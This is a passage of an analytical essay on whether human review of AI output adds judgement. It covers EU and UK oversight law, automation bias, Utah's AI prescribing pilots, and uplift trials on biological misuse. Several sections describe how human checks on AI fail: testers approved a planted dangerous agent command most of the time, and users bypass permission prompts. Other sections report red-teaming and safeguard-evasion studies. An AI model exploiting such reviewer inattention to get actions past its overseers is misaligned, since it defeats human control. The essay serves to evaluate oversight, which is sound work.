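If a model gives a particular answer once in a hundred attempts, a person who prompts it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting that answer at least once. The person can publish that answer and discard the rest, and a signature or proof would correctly confirm that the model produced it. Readers would probably assume, wrongly, that the answer is typical of the model.

Attested hardware could number its runs, so anyone shown run 300 would know to ask about the previous 299. But the person could experiment on another machine first and run only the successful prompt on the attested one.

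### How far the symmetry goes

Checks for AI have the same basic weakness as checks for humans, because evidence that one member of a hybrid is present doesn't rule out the other. A person may have chosen a model's signed output, just as a program may be involved when someone answers a CAPTCHA.

A stronger check could verify more about a model's computation than about a person's thinking. Hardware can record the numbers a model computes, and anyone with the same weights and inputs can rerun the computation and get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. A person's thinking leaves no such record. An examiner can keep phones out of the hall and question candidates afterwards, as greCAPTCHA questions authors, but cannot replay the reasoning that led to an answer.

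A service could therefore, in principle, admit only agents that run in attested hardware, start from published configuration files and keep a complete record of what they read. If the record showed no instructions from the owner for a week, that would be good evidence that the owner had not steered the agent directly during that week, and much better evidence than Moltbook's readers had. But the owner could still influence the agent indirectly, for example by posting something for it to read under another account. The record would include that post but would not show that the owner had posted it.

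## Does human approval add judgement or only presence?

Readers of Moltbook wanted posts that no person had shaped, whereas a patient whose treatment plan was drafted by software wants a doctor to have thought about it. Like the bank clerk's click, the doctor's signature is evidence of judgement only if the doctor would probably have refused to sign a bad plan.

### What a reviewer can contribute

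The first argument for a human in the loop is that a person can consider context that software lacks. Software that scores benefit claims uses only what is on the form, but a caseworker may learn that a claimant missed three appointments because she was in hospital. The policy scholar Ben Green criticises oversight rules in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), but he accepts this argument. He points out that public policies have vague and conflicting goals, so officials need discretion to fit a decision to the person concerned.

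A reviewer can also be held responsible, because a person can explain a refusal, admit a mistake and answer for it in court. A person can also listen. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones. A hearing has some value even when the outcome stays the same, but only if the listener could have changed it.

Utah's medical licensing board made the argument from context against a pilot that has let an AI handle some prescription renewals since January 2026. The board wrote that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses and watch for side effects, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A seemingly routine renewal may be a doctor's only check on the patient that year.

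### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with several exceptions, "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Green quotes two regulators who say that token human approval does not exempt a decision from this rule, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. A body of European data protection authorities wrote that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner wrote that Article 22 still applies if a human has merely "rubberstamped" the decision.

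In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a decision split between two companies. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving an assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. In that case, a credit agency can't escape Article 22 just because a person at a bank signs the refusal.

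The current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, to enable human overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or bodies, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for police and border control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the earliest of these duties take effect on 2 December 2027.

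Reviewers who know about automation bias may still show it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for countering the bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the reviewers' employer decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

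The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced the UK's version of Article 22. The change took full effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

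People subject to a solely automated decision can ask for information, make their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. An organisation that can show meaningful human involvement doesn't owe them these safeguards, so it has a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local government technology office, says that review should be timely, meaningful and competent. The same section of the Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services, for which a human's presence is enough. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human had an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision".

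None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the reviewer has a stop button and a training certificate, but measuring how often the reviewer presses the button when needed would take an experiment.

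### How many errors survive

Let N be the number of cases, e the machine's error rate, and a the chance that the reviewer agrees when the machine is wrong. The number of errors that survive review is

N × e × a.

Suppose a benefits officer reviews 400 recommendations in a seven-hour day, which leaves 63 seconds for each. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, 20 of the recommendations are wrong. If the officer agrees with four out of five of those, 16 errors remain after the review.

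The officer may also overturn correct recommendations. If o is the chance of that, review adds

N × (1 − e) × o

new errors. At 2%, the officer would overturn seven or eight of the 380 correct recommendations, and the office would end the day with about 24 errors instead of the 20 that the software would have made alone. To do any good, an officer who catches only four errors must overturn fewer than four correct recommendations, or about 1% of them.

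More time per case should help, but the officer has only so much. If a proper reading takes five minutes, there is time for 84 cases. Assume that such a reading catches 80% of errors and overturns nothing correct:

| What the officer does | Errors left at the end of the day |
|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 |
| Skims all 400, catching one error in five | 16 |
| Does the same but overturns 2% of correct recommendations | about 24 |
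| Reads 84 random cases properly | about 17 |
| Reads the 84 cases the software is least sure of, which contain half the errors | 12 |

The last option works best if the software can identify the doubtful cases. However, the other 316 decisions would then have no human involvement, so Article 22 could apply to them. An employer who wants to avoid that has a reason to prefer 400 quick glances, even though they catch fewer errors.

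### What happens when the advice is wrong

Experimenters can measure a by giving reviewers advice that they know to be wrong. In 2025 Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and others asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with advice from a simulated AI. When the AI showed no racial preference or gave no advice, participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When it favoured one group, participants followed its preference up to 90% of the time. An employer who tested these reviewers without the AI would have found them fair and would not have learned that they tended to follow its bias.

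Doctors in another 2025 experiment resisted more of the bad advice. Ihsan Qazi and others gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received a language model's ordinary recommendations, and half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those fell by about 23 percentage points. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than total deference would have caused, though the sample was small.

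Evidence from government decisions is older and mostly comes from real use. Green reports that police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges make the opposite mistake by often overruling software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. Green cites evidence that this has inflated detention rates and widened racial disparities.

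Green cites several experiments in which explaining the software's reasoning didn't help. Some explanations made people trust the software more even when it was wrong.

### Approving commands all day

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, traditionally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and says that people stop paying close attention when they approve so many. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

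An approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are using judgement. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept everything by reflex. But someone can reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the 39% doesn't measure how well users spot danger.

Anthropic tested whether human approval adds judgement by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. Partway through each session, one ordinary request changed into a clearly dangerous command. Only the on-screen text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

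At a catch rate of 13.6%, more than 17 of the benefits officer's 20 wrong recommendations would go uncaught. With so many testers, chance could move the result by only about two percentage points either way. A more serious concern is that the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they may not have behaved like developers with something to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, since it published the test to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. The fall to 5% may partly be a selection effect, because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests.

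Many users no longer review individual commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run on full automatic approval and that experienced users do so more often. A standing rule approves a command before it exists, so the approval can't include a judgement about that command.

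Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it concedes in the earlier post that someone who now checks every action carefully might be worse off with the automated check.

### Cover for a bad system

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make matters worse by reassuring the public about systems that shouldn't be in use. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who similarly complains that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

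Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the likelihood that a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it may never change a sentence. If it does change sentences, the court should ask whether it is good enough to do so, and relying on a judge's discretion doesn't resolve either problem.

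When an automated system fails, a human reviewer who had little control over it can take the blame, which protects the system and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Green discusses a case that fits this description. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the investigators. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility, because they had chosen to put the system into use.

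There are good replies to both arguments. Green's own evidence includes child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors. His proposed remedy is "institutional oversight", under which an agency would have to justify the software in writing, show evidence that the planned human review works, and win public approval before using either. That could keep a bad system out of an office, but it takes place before any case arrives, so it can't help the claimant who was in hospital. Green also opposes simply abandoning human review, and a defender of reviewers could accept most of his argument and conclude that agencies should test their reviewers.

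As for Elish's argument, blaming one person doesn't have to excuse another. A detective who arrests a man solely because of a software match has done the job badly, even if the chief bought poor software. Reviewers who expect to answer for their mistakes may also check more carefully. Blaming them is unfair when they lack the time, information or authority to do better, as with the benefits officer who has 63 seconds per case.

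Contracts can also keep liability with the company. Utah let Nolla Health start using AI to prescribe acne treatment in October 2026. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from limiting the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. An injured patient can therefore pursue the company as well as any doctor who approved the prescription.

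### Testing the reviewer

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to plant errors. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into screeners' X-ray images. The benefits office could add one false recommendation a day and cancel it if the officer approved it. After 20 working days, the office could easily tell an officer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 20%, but not from one who catches 70%, because chance alone shifts a score based on 20 cases by about nine percentage points.

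Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that planted errors can reveal inattention, but it didn't test whether planting them makes reviewers more attentive. Regular planting might keep reviewers alert, because they would see errors more often and know that someone was tracking how many they caught. But it could also teach them to recognise the planted cases, so the planted errors need to resemble the ones the machine makes.

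Another design asks reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. Suppose the officer, working alone, is wrong in 10% of cases, and those errors are unrelated to the software's. Both would be wrong in 0.5% of cases, or two a day, and they would disagree on 56, which someone would have to resolve. They would probably share more errors, because some cases are hard for both. Reading all 400 files properly would also take about 33 hours a day, the work of nearly five officers, and the office probably bought the software to avoid hiring them.

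Reviewers also need the power to refuse, which both the AI Act and the European guidance on the GDPR require. That power is not sufficient, since the American judges had it and often used it badly. How an employer handles refusals also matters. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for any override but nothing for an agreement, which makes agreeing easier. Green lists this among the practices that researchers should still evaluate.

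Some guidance, by contrast, warns that a decision may count as automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. Suppose the benefits office responded by telling its officer to overturn 10% of recommendations. An officer who caught all 20 errors each day would still have to overturn 20 correct recommendations to meet the target.

The AI Act requires a second reviewer for remote identification, but this helps less than it might seem. If each of two people independently approves a wrong match 80% of the time, both approve it 64% of the time. If they share a bias, such as too much trust in facial recognition, the figure will be closer to 80%.

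### Utah's staged pilots

Utah has tried to make human review depend on results. The renewal pilot that the medical board objected to uses software from the company Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's doctors are to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. An early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident but it was too soon for firm conclusions.

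Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%, so they weren't approving everything. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and agreed with the AI in most of them, which raised agreement to 97%.

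The second doctor examined only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so a second opinion could raise the 97% figure but never lower it. If second doctors had also checked the 91% of cases in which the first had agreed, they might have found renewals that were approved too easily. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. High agreement also doesn't mean that the AI handled most requests. Nonalgorithmic cites state data, published by the radio station KUER, in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September.

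Nolla's acne pilot is more cautious at the start, partly because its AI issues new prescriptions. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
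3. From then on, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has escalated.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

The agreement target measures the AI's quality only if the doctors are paying attention, since doctors who approved everything on reflex would produce 100% agreement. Having two doctors review independently reduces this risk, and planting a few errors would show how much remains. The safety target could also miss serious harm. If the AI seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm among the first 100. Seeing no harm among 500 patients would rule out only rates above about 0.6%, at the same 5% level. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for drugs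 that can kill.

By the third stage, the doctor's review mainly protects later patients, because a patient has already had the prescription for days or weeks by the time the doctor finds a problem. The review may also miss every bad prescription. Suppose the AI issues ten in a month and none causes a side effect that the patient reports. If the doctor reviews a random 10% of prescriptions, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the doctor recognises only half of the bad prescriptions in the sample, the chance of finding any falls to about 40%.

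## Does the pair do more than either part alone?

Utah has doctors review an AI's prescriptions in the hope that the two together will make fewer mistakes than the AI would alone. The same possibility is alarming when the person means harm. Before releasing a model, developers try to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon, and the easiest way is to question the model by itself, which checks only one part of the pair. If a person and a model can do together what neither can do alone, then poor scores for each separately set no limit on what the pair might achieve.

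### Uplift and synergy

Let H be the success rate of people working without AI, A the success rate of the AI alone, and P that of the pair. Then

uplift = P − H

synergy = P − max(H, A),

where max(H, A) is the larger of the two. Uplift is the amount by which the AI improves on the person's other resources. In most misuse trials those include the internet, so a fact that anyone could find with a search engine adds nothing to uplift. Synergy is the amount by which the pair beats its better member. It can never be greater than uplift, because max(H, A) is at least as large as H.

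Uplift can be positive while synergy is negative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%. The uplift was 14 percentage points and the synergy was −4 points, so the participants would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. The researchers who ran that experiment also had people classify photographs of birds. People alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%, so uplift and synergy were both 9 points.

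The difference seems to have come from how often the pair chose the right member when only one was right. This rough estimate assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that the pair is right when both members are right and wrong when both are wrong. On the hotel reviews, exactly one member would be right in about 48% of cases. To reach 69% accuracy overall, the pair would have had to choose the right member in about 60% of those cases, whereas always siding with the AI would have been correct in 69% of them. On the birds, the pair would have had to choose correctly in about 86% of such cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

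Testing the parts separately gives a ceiling for the pair's performance only if synergy is zero or negative. An evaluator who tested people and the AI separately on the bird task would have put the ceiling at 81%, but the pair scored 90%.

### What hundreds of experiments found

The 2024 paper is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some experiments measured accuracy and others speed or quality, so the researchers put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, by dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the scores and correcting for small samples. Average uplift was 0.64 and average synergy was −0.23. AI usually helped people, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two working alone.

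Synergy depended heavily on which member of the pair was better. It averaged 0.46 where people outperformed the AI and −0.54 where the AI outperformed people. It also varied with the kind of task, averaging −0.27 when participants chose among fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or a picture, although the 0.19 could be due to chance. Planning an attack is more like creating something than choosing from a list, but about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing.

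Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore sets up a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier study. The pattern is much the same, with average uplift of 0.53 and average synergy of −0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the synergy estimate is based on a small part of the evidence.

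Both uplift and synergy were higher in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Dividing the work may not have caused the difference, but the association matters for misuse because attackers can divide the work however they like.

The negative average is limited reassurance for two other reasons. Results varied so much between experiments that synergy could be strongly positive on some tasks, and an attacker needs only one such task. Part of the loss comes from people overruling a model that is better than they are, and someone who learns to follow the model can recover that part of the loss without becoming more skilled.

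The 2024 study also left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone but can do with the other's help, such as physical work. A language model without a robot cannot handle laboratory equipment, so it scores zero alone, and any uplift it gives a novice in the lab is also synergy. Testing the model with questions can measure how accurately it answers them, but not how much of that information a novice could put into practice.

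### A thousand people ask for medical advice

A medical trial shows that a pair can do much worse than the model alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients with symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, including GPT-4o, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

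| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the model users at choosing an action and significantly better at naming conditions. Uplift and synergy were therefore both negative for naming conditions.

Information was lost both when users described their symptoms and when they chose among the models' suggestions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of what the model needed, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. As a result, the models named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations. Many users then failed to pick out that condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation,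 of which only 34% were correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate.

The models in the trial are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the trial also tested two ways of predicting such failures without human participants, and neither worked well. A model's scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with that model. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated users did better than the real ones and varied less.

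An evaluator who tests only the components can therefore overestimate or underestimate what the pair can do. Anyone who judged these models by their scores alone would have greatly overestimated their benefit to patients, and the same error in a misuse evaluation would exaggerate the danger. In the bird experiment, anyone who tested the parts separately would have underestimated the pair. An evaluator can't tell from the model's score which error they are making.

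### Trials of misuse

Early studies of whether AI helps people misuse biology mostly tested written plans and information retrieval. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 exercise by the research institute RAND and another by OpenAI as examples. Such studies can show whether AI improves a plan, but not whether a novice could carry it out.

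*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. That result contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues add that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants and usually tested one model at a time.

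Zhang and colleagues let novices use several models on difficult written and programming tasks. Two other recent trials took place in working laboratories and used harmless procedures in place of dangerous ones. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025), and Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial so far.

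| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result with AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 employees with no laboratory experience | An OpenAI model plus the internet, against the internet only | Finishing a three-day procedure at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several models, against the internet only | Accuracy on eight sets of computer-based tasks | over 17% | about 5% |
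| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Models from three developers plus the internet, against the internet only | Finishing three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The Los Alamos result is compatible with AI having no effect. If four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, a random split would put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. Participants could try again, and the paper reports that four of five eventually succeeded with AI and three of five without. However, its account of the separate attempts adds up to only two of five without AI. An expert briefly helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers present the study as a test of whether such measurements are feasible and do not claim to have measured an effect.

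Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as those without it, at over 17% compared with about 5%. Their headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. On three of the four task sets with an expert baseline, novices using AI beat experts who had the internet but no AI. AI showed no benefit on one set of tasks, perhaps because the researchers had already given every participant the key scientific paper.

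Novices with AI mostly scored lower than the best model alone. On one test, they scored 25% and the model scored 49%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best single model scored 21%. The pair may really have outperformed both of its members there, but the evidence is weak because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online and the researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early.

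In the trial, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, but the safeguards of mid-2025 seem to have done little to slow novices.

### What the laboratory trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues recruited people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but no written procedures and no training beyond safety and a four-hour course on using language models. The models had no safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

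Few people succeeded in either group, so only a large effect would have shown up clearly. Let p₀ be the success rate without AI, p₁ the rate with AI, and n the number of people in each group. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the difference has to be about

p₁ − p₀ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √{[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n}.

With a p₀ of 6.6% and 76 people per group, p₁ is about 20%. AI would have had to triple the success rate for the trial to detect the effect reliably, and slightly more under the stricter test the researchers used. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

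The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one. Other measurements from the trial suggest AI helped somewhat. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. On the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

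After seeing the results, they also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. The estimated success rate with AI was 1.4 times the rate without, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a doubling.

Participants who had the models rated them less helpful as the weeks went by, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for some of the work but often made mistakes on a task that required specific materials. Novices had trouble telling wrong answers from right ones.

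### Why the results date quickly

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and warned against using them as an estimate of the worst case. Most of the models in the trial were Anthropic's Claude 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI models such as o3. GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. Later models might make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

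Users may also improve. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. More practice alone may not be enough, because heavier users of the models were no more successful at the one task where the researchers checked this. Better training in how to question a model and test its answers could still help.

More time could also turn partial progress into success. The AI group was ahead at nearly every step when the eight weeks ended, and a determined person could continue for a year.

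The user's expertise probably matters most. A trained scientist might immediately spot a wrong answer that a novice could follow for days, and then ask a better question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know and that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. It adds that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make the system more capable than the model alone. None of the three trials in the table measured what trained scientists could do with AI.

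Some features of the laboratory trial, however, made it easier than a real attempt. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised separate tasks without combining them into a whole project. Someone acting alone would have to do all of this and also get past the safety filters, which the researchers had removed. The 2025 result is probably too low for a stronger model, but it didn't directly estimate how many novices could cause harm.

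Models can also be dangerous together when each seems safe alone, since people can misuse a combination of models that evaluators judged safe separately.

### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Developers have to decide on safeguards before anyone can run a trial as long as the one in 2025. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

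In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Such judgements are difficult to compare over time because the threshold has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons.

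The September decision rested mainly on tests in which people worked with the model. MCNAIR, which published an outside review, points out that these tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Suppose a model would give decisive help to one expert in five. The chance that it would give such help to none of the testers is about 11% with ten testers (0.8¹⁰) and 51% with three.

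In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. One reason to share his doubt is that the samples are small. Another is that the testers have only just received the model. If people need months to learn how to divide the work with it, a test before release will underestimate what the pair can later do.

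### Testing the pair, and what it costs

The formulas give a reason to evaluate models with human-AI teams. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know its uplift, or how much it would add to what people can already do, and measuring that requires people. Measuring synergy as well would show whether cheaper tests of the model alone could set a ceiling on the team's performance. For written tasks, a good design would compare people using the internet, the model alone, people using the model, and experts working without it. Zhang and colleagues tested all four conditions on some of their tasks with only 57 novices.

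Human-AI teams can also be better than people alone at finding a model's faults. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people try to provoke harmful or misleading answers from AI shopping assistants. On average, 4.0% of attempts succeeded when people worked alone and 14.2% when AI agents suggested approaches, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The experiment had no group of AI agents working alone, so it measured uplift but not synergy. Participants also often accepted the agents' assessments with little change, a sign of the automation bias that weakens human approval elsewhere. An evaluation team that uses such agents may therefore find more failures but judge them less independently.

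The instructions that evaluators receive can also change the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods for provoking harmful behaviour in AI systems, and had a language model carry out 22,500 simulated attacks under 45 sets of instructions. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Including examples was associated with more successes, while including explicit definitions of harm was associated with fewer. The size of the effect may differ for human teams. A developer could report a lower risk simply because it worded the instructions differently, and outsiders can't detect this unless it publishes them.

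Such a trial requires people's time more than anything else. Participants in the 2025 laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total, roughly eleven years of full-time work. The researchers would have needed about 250 people in each group and some 74,000 hours to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. They would also have needed a laboratory, staff to supervise it, and assessors who didn't know which group each sample came from.

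Romero-Severson and colleagues note that even their kind of study can take months to plan and run. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so an eight-week trial that began with one model might have finished as the next came out. Waiting for the results would delay each release by months, but if the model were released first, the trial could inform safeguards only afterwards.

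Researchers can reduce the cost by measuring participants' progress through each step instead of counting only those who finish, since nearly every participant then provides some information. They can also use automated tests to decide when a new model differs enough to justify another trial. Replacing the participants with simulated users would be cheaper still, but the medical trial is a good reason not to rely on simulations.

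Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and recommend that statistical significance no longer be the main goal. They suggest recording in detail where people get stuck and how the AI helps, because that can show where a safeguard would work. This approach is sensible for designing safeguards, but a developer that has promised to act when a model crosses a threshold still needs an estimate of how much the model helps.

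Trials with harmless substitutes also leave some doubt about how well people would do the dangerous task. Evaluation is easier in cybersecurity, where competitions and recorded intrusions provide evidence of what people and models achieve together on real systems.

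## How much of an attack still needs a human?

Some people in the security industry expect AI to carry out cyberattacks without a human. In TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an executive at the software company GitLab argues that attackers now have a clear roadmap for running multi-stage attacks with AI, and that defenders need agents of their own. A person is the slowest part of an attack and can be arrested, so attackers have good reason to do without one if they can. If attacks do stop needing people, defenders should prepare for attacks at machine speed and worry less about finding the person responsible.

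The opposing view is that an attack will always involve a person, because somebody wants something from it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their goals fundamentally. OpenAI counts a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, among other things, it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal", which still leaves someone to supply the goal. A thief also needs somewhere to put the money, and an impostor needs someone to impersonate. Defenders who find the person at one of those points can stop any number of programs at once.

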